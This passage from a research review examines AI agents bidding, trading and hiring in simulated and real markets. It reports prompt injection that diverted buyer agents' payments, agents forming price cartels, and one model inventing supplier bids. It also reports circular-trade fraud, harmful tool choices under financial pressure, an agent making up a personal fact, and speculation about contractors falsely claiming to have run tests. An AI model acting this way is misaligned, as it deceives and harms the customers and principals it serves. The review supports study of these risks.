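Another approach is to pay agents for accurate forecasts. Suppose the platform pays a bonus of $1 × (1 − (r − y)²), where r is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 0.5 chance of success earns 75 cents on average if it reports 0.5 and 59 cents if it reports 0.9. Economists call a payment rule "proper" if, like this one, it makes the honest forecast the most profitable.

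But agents may gain by exaggerating when the forecast also decides who gets the job. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the platform can allow for this by requiring a higher forecast than the chance of success it actually wants. Suppose it wants agents with a true chance of at least 0.7, and getting the job is worth $0.04 to the agent. Exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 costs the agent (0.9 − 0.7)² = $0.04 of its bonus, exactly what the job is worth. If the platform accepts only forecasts of 0.9 or more, agents with a true chance above 0.7 will exaggerate as much as they need to qualify, while weaker agents would lose more of the bonus than the job is worth.

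This works only if the bonus is large relative to the value of the job. An agent at the 0.7 threshold loses only 9 cents by forecasting 1.0, so if the job is worth more than that, some weaker agents will claim certainty and get the job. To screen for a job worth $1 to the contractor, the platform would have to multiply the bonus by about 11. The platform also needs an outcome to score each forecast against, and a contractor that doesn't get the job never produces one.

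*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the squared-error rule above no longer rewards honesty if the forecaster is risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues found signs of risk aversion in several models, which turned down more contracts than their own estimates justified.

A payment rule can only encourage an agent to report what it believes. If A expects to succeed 90% of the time, it will say so under any of these rules. Training could improve the belief. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used a similar squared-error reward to train a small model in a simulated environment. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, the more important ability for bidding, but had more difficulty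 telling which attempts at the same task would succeed.

### Contracts that allow for uncertain costs

Posters could also pay for the tokens a job uses, which Bai and colleagues expect to remain the most practical arrangement for now. The contractor would no longer lose money by underestimating its costs, but it would have less reason to control them. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that contractors could instead list their chance of success at different token budgets and let the poster choose how much to spend. Contractors would then need to predict their own performance even better than they would for a single bid.

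Splitting a job into stages may be more realistic. Ouyang and colleagues trained a predictor on past runs. Before work began, it was on average slightly worse than the best alternative. Once the agent had started, the predictor's errors in estimating the remaining cost were 28% smaller than those of the best alternative. A poster could therefore pay a fixed fee for a short first stage and then agree on a price for the rest.

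## Failures found in simulated markets: manipulation, fraud, price collapse and collusion

Agents in other simulated markets have deceived buyers, undercut each other into bankruptcy and agreed to keep prices high, as well as doing accidental harm by misjudging their own ability. Most of these agents trade meals, cars or snacks, so the risk of similar failures in markets for code and reports depends on which design features caused them.

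### The advantage of replying first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test market in which agents for up to 100 customers buy from agents for up to 300 businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and service firms in another. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. It searches for businesses, messages some of them, collects offers and pays for one. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. If the items cost $10 on average, an order bought for $9 gains the customer $11 if it meets every requirement and loses $9 if it doesn't.

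Given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest total gain possible. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it saw, but this did not improve its choices.

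Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that agents tend to accept early offers. Agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, but this ratio is imprecise because its denominator is close to zero. At the low end, GPT-4.1 chose the first service firm's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

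It is also unclear how much quality the customers gave up. A related test of search rankings used three identical businesses, and if the offers in this test were identical too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. A better test would make the later offers cheaper and measure how large a discount an agent passes up.

The same bias could appear in a labour market where bids arrive one by one and the poster may hire at any moment. It would probably do more damage there than it does among restaurants, because a good bid takes time to prepare. A contractor that inspects the code before naming a price would lose to one that guesses. The platform could prevent this by holding all bids until a deadline. Diagon and AI-Work both gather the bids before anyone chooses, so a fast reply has no advantage in either.

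Free bids could also flood the market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents contacted the system up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Contractors would have a similar incentive to send many bids if bidding cost nothing and early bids had an advantage. The small fee per bid that Shahidi and colleagues suggest would weaken that incentive.

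### Businesses that manipulate customers' agents

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some of it imitated dishonest advertising, with invented awards and reviews or false warnings about competitors. The rest was prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction that the customer's agent must obey.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the false advertising and the prompt injection. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the false advertising, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful prompt injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to both false advertising and prompt injection, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

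Newer models seem better at recognising lies. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. This ability is less useful to a poster that has only the contractor's own account of its skills.

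Invented awards should work best in labour markets without reliable records. In Diagon, posters can look up what earlier customers paid, so they have real evidence to weigh against a false claim in a proposal. They also read the finished work before deciding how much to pay, whereas the restaurants' customers never judge a delivered meal. A dishonest contractor could therefore use false claims in a proposal to get hired, then misleading text in a report to get paid more. An automatic test that only runs the code would be much harder to influence in this way.

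### Price collapse

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), a Princeton study, uses one simulated market to study price wars and another to study fraud. In the price-war market, five firms run by language models sell the same product for a simulated year. Each day, every firm sets its price and chooses how much stock to buy at $1 a unit. About 30 customers arrive, and each compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. Firms pay $2 a day in overheads and leave permanently if their cash falls below zero.

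Karten and colleagues measure stability by the share of firms that go bankrupt, the volatility of prices, the average price relative to unit cost, and the volume of sales. These are the results when each customer compared three firms:

| Model running the firms | Firms bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

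The Gemini firms cut their prices below $1 until most of them failed, and the survivor then raised its price. The GPT firms followed a similar pattern. Each percentage covers only 15 firms, five in each of three runs, so small differences mean little.

The market's design makes bankruptcy likely even if no firm sells below cost. A firm with an equal share of customers sells six units a day and needs a price of $1.33 to cover its stock and overheads. The published profit formula also deducts 5% of a firm's cash every day as a tax. Under that formula, a firm that buys and sells nothing would use up its initial $500 in about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. When customers compare all five firms, the cheapest gets every sale until its stock runs out, so the other four can fail while charging sensible prices.

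This helps explain why instructions often failed to prevent bankruptcies. Karten and colleagues told some firms never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm and three firms had these instructions, between 13% and 20% of firms went bankrupt. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% still failed in the Gemini and GPT markets, and bankruptcies in the Gemini market fell to 7% only when all five firms followed the instructions. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if all of them had the instructions. A firm that refuses to match a rival's price loses its customers but still has to pay its overheads.

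Training was more effective. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the outcomes of simulated markets. This raised the stability score from 0.39 to 0.64. The score is the share of surviving firms multiplied by one minus normalised price volatility. The survival rate of untrained competitors in the same market rose from zero to 68%. However, the training markets lasted only 32 days, and the competitors were fixed copies of the original model. Rivals that adapt might learn to take customers from a firm that never cuts its price.

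The trained firms also charged about $2, 50% more than the break-even price. Customers pay that difference, but the overall score that Karten and colleagues use to rank models does not include it. The score combines stability, fraud prevention, sellers' profits and "welfare", measured by whether the market survives. Five firms that agreed on a high, steady price would do well on every part except fraud prevention, which does not apply to this market.

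A labour auction resembles the hardest version of the price-war market, because whoever posts the job normally sees every bid. Contractors hold no stock, but they pay for the tokens they use to bid, so those that keep losing auctions can run out of money. Prices would collapse if many contractors had the same skills and either underestimated their token bills or kept bidding at a loss to outlast their rivals. Recovery should be easier than in Agent Bazaar, since an owner can switch off an idle agent and bring it back when prices rise. So a sole survivor could charge high prices only briefly, unless newcomers found it hard to build a reputation.

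### One seller with many identities

The fraud market in Agent Bazaar has 12 sellers and 12 buyers of used cars. One dishonest principal controls three, six or nine of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car worth $5,000 loses $40,000. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase. When one of the principal's sellers falls below 30% positive ratings, the principal replaces it with a new identity that starts at 80%. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

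Buyers avoided most of the fraud. The dishonest identities received less than 5% of revenue when there were three, and 10% to 17% when there were nine. Bids fell from about ten a round to six, although some of this decline was sensible because only three honest sellers remained. The dishonest identities had average ratings of 40% to 50%, compared with nearly 100% for honest sellers, but buyers did not use this difference consistently.

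Karten and colleagues then told buyers to compare the price with the claimed quality and to check whether the seller's rating fitted the description. With six dishonest identities and Gemini as the buyer, these instructions reduced the dishonest identities' share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Further training added little, raising the share of dishonest listings the buyer detected from 88% to 92%.

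A new identity is valuable here because it starts with a much better rating than the old identity had. The same would be true in AI-Work if a contractor with a poor record could change identity. Diagon removes the incentive to switch by starting newcomers at zero, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A refundable deposit for each new identity might deter fraud while disadvantaging them less.

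Fraud of this kind would be hardest to stop in work whose faults appear late. Car buyers in Agent Bazaar learn the true quality straight after paying, so bad ratings accumulate quickly, but a security review that misses a serious flaw may look good for months. Posters may also approve bad work, as posters in Diagon sometimes did, so a dishonest contractor could keep a good record for longer than a dishonest car seller.

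Connected identities could also create false records by trading with each other. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee economy, agents under pressure to meet targets planned and carried out circular trades, a known form of accounting fraud in which firms trade among themselves to make business look better than it is. Contractors could hire each other for trivial jobs and pay in full, but this would work only if the platform gave those jobs the same weight as work for unconnected customers. Weighting each rating by the number of different customers would help, but only if the platform could tell which customers shared an owner.

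### Collusion

Software could keep prices high before language models could run a business. Karten and colleagues recount a 2020 study in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. The algorithms learned by trying prices and recording the profits. When one undercut the other, a temporary price war followed, then both gradually returned to the high price.

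Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated this kind of experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents also quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Fortune reports a similar result from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where trading bots colluded in simulated financial markets.

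In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, newer models colluded with little encouragement. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

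In theory, collusion among eight sellers can last if each values a dollar in the next round at 87.5 cents or more. An agent told to maximise its total profit has no reason to discount the next round, so even eight bidders may be too few to protect the poster from collusion.

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests similar behaviour in a longer simulation where agents run competing vending machines. Tangermann reports in Futurism that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel there. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, invented supplier bids and set a record average final balance of $11,182. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung ran a related study of 20 commercial models, and Soltes calls the agents' misconduct deliberate and aimed at profit (Harvard Gazette, 2026). These results show what agents can do when their main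 goal is a high balance, but agents that notice they are in a test may behave differently in a real business.

Inventing a competing bid could also work in a labour market, where a poster might tell one contractor that another had offered to do the job for less. Posters can't do this in Diagon because they can only accept or reject sealed bids, but they could on a platform that let the two sides negotiate privately. Such a platform could counter the tactic by confirming whether the lower bid exists.

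Agents collude in Anthropic's experiment but ruin each other in Agent Bazaar, partly because Agent Bazaar's firms see only some of their rivals' prices and have to guess how much stock to buy, which makes coordination harder. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's tests used Claude models, and the only firms in Agent Bazaar that avoided bankruptcy also ran on a Claude model. Their steady price of $1.94, well above the break-even price, may have been a mild form of collusion.

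### Telling a cartel from ordinary high prices

In a cartel, sellers agree to keep prices up. In tacit collusion, they keep prices up without an agreement, usually because each expects the others to punish a price cut. But prices can also be high because costs are high, because only one seller is left or because nobody has reconsidered an old price.

Suppose two contractors compete for one job each round. The job costs either of them $1, and the poster would pay up to $5. Full competition would bring the price close to $1, and a perfect cartel would charge $5. If the contractors charge $3, their profit is halfway between the competitive and cartel levels. This comparison shows how far prices are from the competitive level, but not why.

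To find the reason, a researcher can make one contractor undercut the other. At $3, each contractor wins half the jobs and earns $1 a round on average. A contractor that bids $2.90 and wins the job earns $1.90, a gain of 90 cents. If its rival then bids at cost for four rounds, the contractor loses $4 of profit, so undercutting does not pay. If the rival does nothing, undercutting earns an extra 90 cents every round. The reaction therefore helps to identify the cause:

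| Cause of the high price | What happens after one seller cuts its price |
|---|---|
| Collusion | Rivals cut their prices for a while, then return to the old level |
| Ordinary competition with high costs | The seller that cut its price loses money |
| Habit or neglect | Rivals do not react, and the seller gains customers |
| Only one seller left | No rival can react, but a new seller could enter at a lower price |

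Researchers can also erase the agents' memory of earlier rounds. An agent without memory cannot punish past behaviour, so if the price stays high, there must be another cause. Copies of the same model may, for example, reason alike and independently choose the same price. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name without being told to.

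By these standards, the private messages in Anthropic's pricing experiment are clear evidence of a cartel. The matching prices without messages are weaker evidence, because identical sellers would also charge the same price under full competition. That price would equal the wholesale price, so sellers that all charge 15 when the wholesale price is 10 may be colluding. AI-Work's contractors also charged well above their costs, but this does not look like collusion. Public prices should help a cartel catch members that undercut it, but the contractors' prices fell further when past prices were public.

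Collusion in cognitive work is most likely when a few contractors compete repeatedly for similar jobs and can see past prices or send private messages. Small standardised jobs, such as converting thousands of files from one format to another, fit this description. Custom work fits it less well, because a low bid might mean that the job is easy or that the contractor has underestimated its costs, so the other contractors could not tell whether to punish it. A platform could make collusion harder by blocking private messages between bidders and publishing average prices instead of individual ones.

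### When extra demand does not reach wages

Agents can also fail to change their prices when circumstances call for it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents. The agents earn wages, buy food and talk to one another, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The simulation records every transaction, so the researchers can trace where the money goes.

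In runs with 12 times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about 3.1 times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance, so the share of revenue paid as wages fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

These figures compare separate two-week runs with few or many tourists, so they do not show how agents react when a quiet town suddenly becomes busy. They also partly reflect the simulation's design. Each menu starts with preset prices, which change only if an owner uses the price-setting tool. Agents used it about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest that simply reminding owners that they can raise wages might change the result, but did not test this.

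The agents were also slow to spend. When Regmi and colleagues gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each, about 97% of the money was still unspent 13 days later. The researchers estimate that agents spent 3% to 4% of the gift, compared with 20% to 50% for human households, although human studies often follow spending for months.

Short runs can make a slowly changing market look static. The correlation between agents' wealth rankings at the start and their later rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the single run that lasted 26 weeks. Replacing the agents' model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23%, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality in six runs.

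Prices in a labour auction are less likely to stay fixed through neglect, because contractors must price each job separately. This could still happen if contractors published price lists, worked under long contracts or copied an old pricing rule from their notes. Flat prices would not always be a fault. If owners can copy agents freely, supply can grow with demand, so pay should rise only when something limits supply, such as a concurrency cap or a shortage of contractors with a particular skill.

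### What agents do when they are losing money

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, connects three experiments on what happens after agent-run businesses get into trouble. In the first, agents ran the businesses in a simulated supply chain, and many went bankrupt because of ordinary coordination failures. The second examined which tools agents used to recover their losses. In the third, agents that control a web browser went through a simulated checkout whose design obscured the fact that the purchase was illegal.

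Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the choices were often harmful. Hollbeck and colleagues first tested models available when they submitted the paper. In December 2026 they repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two that had been modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. Results from those two are weak evidence about products with their safeguards intact.

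Linking the experiments shows how one failure could lead to another, but the probability of the whole sequence is harder to estimate. An agent must lose money, then choose a harmful tool, then complete the transaction. If each step had a 30% chance given the previous one, the whole sequence would occur 2.7% of the time. The result also depends on which tools the researchers provide, because an agent might choose a harmful option from a short list but never look for one on its own.

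Contractors could easily come under the same pressure, since those that underestimate their token bills win jobs at a loss. A contractor in financial trouble might skimp on the work or claim to have run tests it never ran. A poster in the same position could underpay, as Diagon's agents did even without a financial crisis. More serious harm would require an agent that controls its own money, has an instruction to recover its losses and can use tools unrelated to the job.

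Principals can remove some of these conditions. An agent that must stop and report to its principal after losing $20 has less reason to take risks than one told to earn the money back. Giving an agent only the tools it needs for the job would also prevent many harmful choices, but it would not stop a contractor from cutting corners in the work.

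## Trials with real people and goods, and the first agent job boards

The agents in Magentic Marketplace and Agent Bazaar traded imaginary meals and cars, so the trades had no real consequences for anyone. Anthropic has since run two trials in which agents traded people's own belongings. Companies have also opened job boards where agents can look for paid work, but most public information about these boards comes from the companies or from individual users.

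### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Each employee had a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The agents used these answers as instructions and traded on Slack, where a program picked them at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Employees could not step in or approve deals. Afterwards they met and exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

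Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time and honoured the deals from only one. Claude Opus 4.5 represented every employee in the honoured market and in one of the others. In the remaining two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented instead by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Employees learned which market was honoured only after completing a survey about all four. More than 500 items were listed in the honoured market, and agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

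Each person's goods and wishes stayed the same from one market to the next, and chance decided who got which model. Differences in results therefore say a good deal about the models themselves:

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
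| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

A difference of about $2.50 is substantial when the median item cost $12. The average employee took part in about five deals, so having Opus instead of Haiku was worth roughly $14 in prices alone. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

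The price estimates cover only completed deals. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate their advantage. The simple averages are even harder to interpret. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model, and much of the rest may come from differences in which items sold.

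Because any price gain for one side is a loss for the other, the gains would cancel out if everyone switched to the stronger model, but anyone who kept the weaker one would lose money. In a labour market, owners might therefore pay for more expensive models mainly to keep up with one another.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to prices. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could easily be chance.

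The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because employees chose their own instructions. Someone who wants a tough agent may also own different goods or set different limits. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' performance. Detailed advice on analysing the market, which helped agents in AI-Work, may matter more than a request to be tough.

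### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Employees with Haiku agents got worse deals but did not seem to notice. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. However, these averages could hide unfair deals if one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller. An Opus agent that charged too much as a seller and paid too little as a buyer would then push the ratings in opposite directions, and the two effects would cancel out.

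Employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The survey therefore does not settle whether people sometimes notice a weaker agent.

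If people can't tell when their agent is weak, competition will do little to drive out weak agents. The owner of a contractor agent sees its income and token bill, but not what a better agent would have earned from the same jobs. A platform could help by publishing how well agents on each model perform at similar work, although Diagon's results suggest that it should hide an individual agent's model from its trading partners.

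Project Deal has other limits as evidence about labour markets. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with a budget it had given them. More importantly, they traded goods rather than work. A used bike already exists when its owner lists it, so the seller doesn't have to predict token costs and can't skimp on the work, and the buyer can inspect the bike at the exchange. The agents did well at finding partners and agreeing on prices, but the trial didn't test whether they could deliver or judge work.

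One agent in the trial made up a fact about itself. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, it explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the role of a human online. The invention was harmless, but a contractor that made up past clients in the same way could mislead someone posting a job.

### Project Swap

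Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic check how accurately each agent represented their tastes.

The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but agents with this accuracy could still make many unwanted trades. Suppose two agents swap books when each believes that its person would prefer the other book, and each belief has an independent 61% chance of being right. However well the agents haggle, both people gain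 from 37% of such swaps, only one gains from 48%, and both lose from 15%.

This helps explain Anthropic's main conclusion that the agents traded well but knew too little about the people they represented, which was the main reason the market fell short. The equivalent problem in a labour market is a poor brief. The retailer's agent could hire a capable contractor at a good price and still receive a summary the retailer does not want.

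Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with the same people and books but different models and instructions. The repeats averaged out luck, such as which agents happened to meet first. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal provides, because Anthropic set the instructions itself instead of comparing people who had chosen different ones.

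The re-runs cannot show how people would react to the results. Someone who received a disappointing book might give the agent more detail next time or stop using it. Over many rounds, those reactions could matter more than the choice of model.

### Rules on the job boards

By 2026, several job boards let agents find paid work. On ClawTasks, agents post and accept bounties in USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per coin. According to besthub.dev's *Clawdbot Evolves*, an agent must put down a 10% deposit when it takes a task, and loses it if the poster rejects the work or the deadline passes.

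A deposit this small does little to deter careless work. On a $10 bounty, an agent that submits worthless text, produced at almost no cost, gains $10 if the poster approves it and loses its $1 deposit if not. It profits if posters approve more than one in 11 of its submissions. In Diagon, posters paid at least 95% of the price for about a quarter of inadequate work.

Claw Earn, a board where the main buyers are humans, asks newcomers for a larger deposit. According to the rules published by AI Agent Store, a contractor deposits 30% on its first task, 20% on the next two and 10% after that. If these are shares of the bounty, worthless work on a first task is profitable only if posters approve more than 23% of it, which is close to the rate in Diagon. So deposits can deter bad work only if posters also check it properly.

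Posters can cheat too, by taking finished work, rejecting it to get a refund and then returning under a new identity. Claw Earn can lock 70% of an untrusted poster's refund until that poster has approved at least three jobs, from three different contractors, worth at least 100 USDC in total. Each outright rejection raises these requirements. Diagon handles this more simply, by guaranteeing every contractor half its price.

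Agents can also hire each other on Claw Earn. AI Agent Store sets a minimum price of 3 USDC for these jobs and a minimum fee of 0.5 USDC, a sixth of the smallest job's price. Such fees discourage the very small jobs that Chiu and colleagues expect, at least on this board.

ClawGig advertises that agents submit competing proposals for each job in under 60 seconds and keep 90% of their earnings, according to Product Hunt's *ClawGig* page. The speed is convenient for the buyer, but it makes the winner's curse more likely on difficult jobs.

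### How much work the boards have

There appear to be no independent measurements of volume, prices, completion, repeat trade or fraud for ClawTasks, ClawGig, BountyBook (another bounty board) or the marketplace that OKX launched in June 2026. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that 50 digital service firms took part in a private trial of the OKX marketplace, and that OKX's marketing chief thinks automated commerce could become a trillion-dollar market within five years. The number of firms indicates early interest and the trillion-dollar figure is a forecast, so neither measures how much work agents have done.

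A job posted on the NEAR blockchain's agent market is a rare record of an individual transaction. In *Write blog post*, growth_hacker offered 20 NEAR, the blockchain's own currency, for a researched article of 2,000 to 3,000 words about agent marketplaces. The job drew 12 bids and is marked "completed". growth_hacker asked the contractor to cite the market's own totals of 494 agents, 2,000 jobs and 12,000 NEAR, or about four jobs per agent and 6 NEAR per job. These totals are unaudited, and the article was partly publicity for the market.

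Accounts from users suggest that work is scarce. Kiro (2026), writing as an AI agent, tested 12 marketplaces over 72 hours in May. OpenWork had three open jobs and 497 past ones, and every task on Claw Earn had expired. Kiro completed one job on OpenWork.

Getting paid can also be difficult. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes a man whose agent joined seven boards in one night but earned no money he could use. One board paid him, but his account at a cryptocurrency exchange could not sign for the payout. Another, Superteam Earn, lets agents win bounties, but only humans can collect the money. Several payments were still pending when he wrote about it.

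These are anecdotes, but they point to problems that the testbeds leave out. Diagon gives every agent two new tasks a round, and its payments always arrive. A real board may fail much earlier, because too few people post work or because contractors can't collect their pay. If many idle agents compete for a few jobs, prices should in theory fall towards token cost. Nobody has published the bids and token bills needed to check this on a live board.

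On RentAHuman, the busiest job board in Kiro's account, agents hire people. Kiro counted more than 11,000 bounties there, of which about 5,500 were complete. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 of the site's bounties and traced 99 (32.7%) to the kind of software connection agents use. This is an imperfect measure of how many agents were hiring, since people can also post through such a connection.

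Mehta and Deshkumar also found six types of abuse on the site, including credential fraud and impersonation. Two people classified the bounties separately and largely agreed. The sample is good evidence that such requests exist, but a posted bounty does not show that anyone accepted it or that the fraud succeeded. The workers are also human, and may recognise and refuse a suspicious job for different reasons than an agent would.

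### What payment records show

The best measurements cover agents' payments to online services for data, software and computing power. Many of these payments use x402, a system in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent signs a payment for what it requested. The payments appear on public blockchains, so researchers can count them, but they can't directly see who controls each account, or wallet.

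Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. Most did not appear to be ordinary trade:

| Type of payment | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: the same wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group | 21.2% |
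| Internal: the payment stayed within a group of linked wallets | 63.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reached a wallet outside any identified group | 15.0% |

Internal payments may be honest, since a company that manages wallets for many agents could create the same pattern by moving money between its own accounts. But such transfers do not show that one independent party has bought something from another.

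Fictitious payments made up 54% of the value. Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine trade over the 280 days was worth between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a named service, and $20.3 million, the amount that could not be proved fictitious. That is between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The upper figure is generous because it still includes payments within linked groups.

The number of payments is easy to inflate because the intermediary that submits them also covers the blockchain fee. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. If a platform rewards activity, its users have an incentive to pay themselves. Simulated markets can avoid this problem because the researchers know which agents are independent and can record why each payment was made.

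Most advertised services also earned little. Ling and colleagues compared the main x402 catalogue with the payment records:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Services advertised on Base | 25,163 |
| Separate wallets that would receive the money | 811 |
| Wallets that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Wallets that had earned at least $10 | 249 |

Two operators had generated 77% of the listings from templates. Among the wallets that had received anything, median lifetime earnings were $3.96. The number of listings is therefore a very misleading measure of how many sellers make a living from agents.

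*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Circle, the company behind USDC, found even smaller payments. The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. The 162,882 buyers spent an average of about $37 each. Circle has an interest in promoting these payments, which makes the low total more believable.

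A one-cent payment is too small to justify much negotiation. In Diagon, each agent spent roughly $1.35 a round on thinking about its trades. Most x402 payments are therefore likely to be automatic purchases at a fixed price, which provide little evidence of how agents would bid for a day's coding or judge a finished report.

### Registered agents and their ratings

Open registers of agents have a similar gap between headline numbers and activity. ERC-8004, which launched in January 2026, gives agents a public identity on a blockchain and lets others rate them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May. About 12,000 of these had a valid description and at least one listed service: 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. Two-thirds of the agents with a usable description advertised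 trading or other financial services for cryptocurrencies, so only a minority offered the kind of work that Diagon's agents do.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 payments in USDC require.

The ratings are also easy to manipulate. The register accepts almost any number as a score, and its own summary is a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if scores could not exceed 100, one more perfect rating would raise the typical agent's average to 90. Such a rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, while the median agent in Xiong and colleagues' payment data had received 70 cents.

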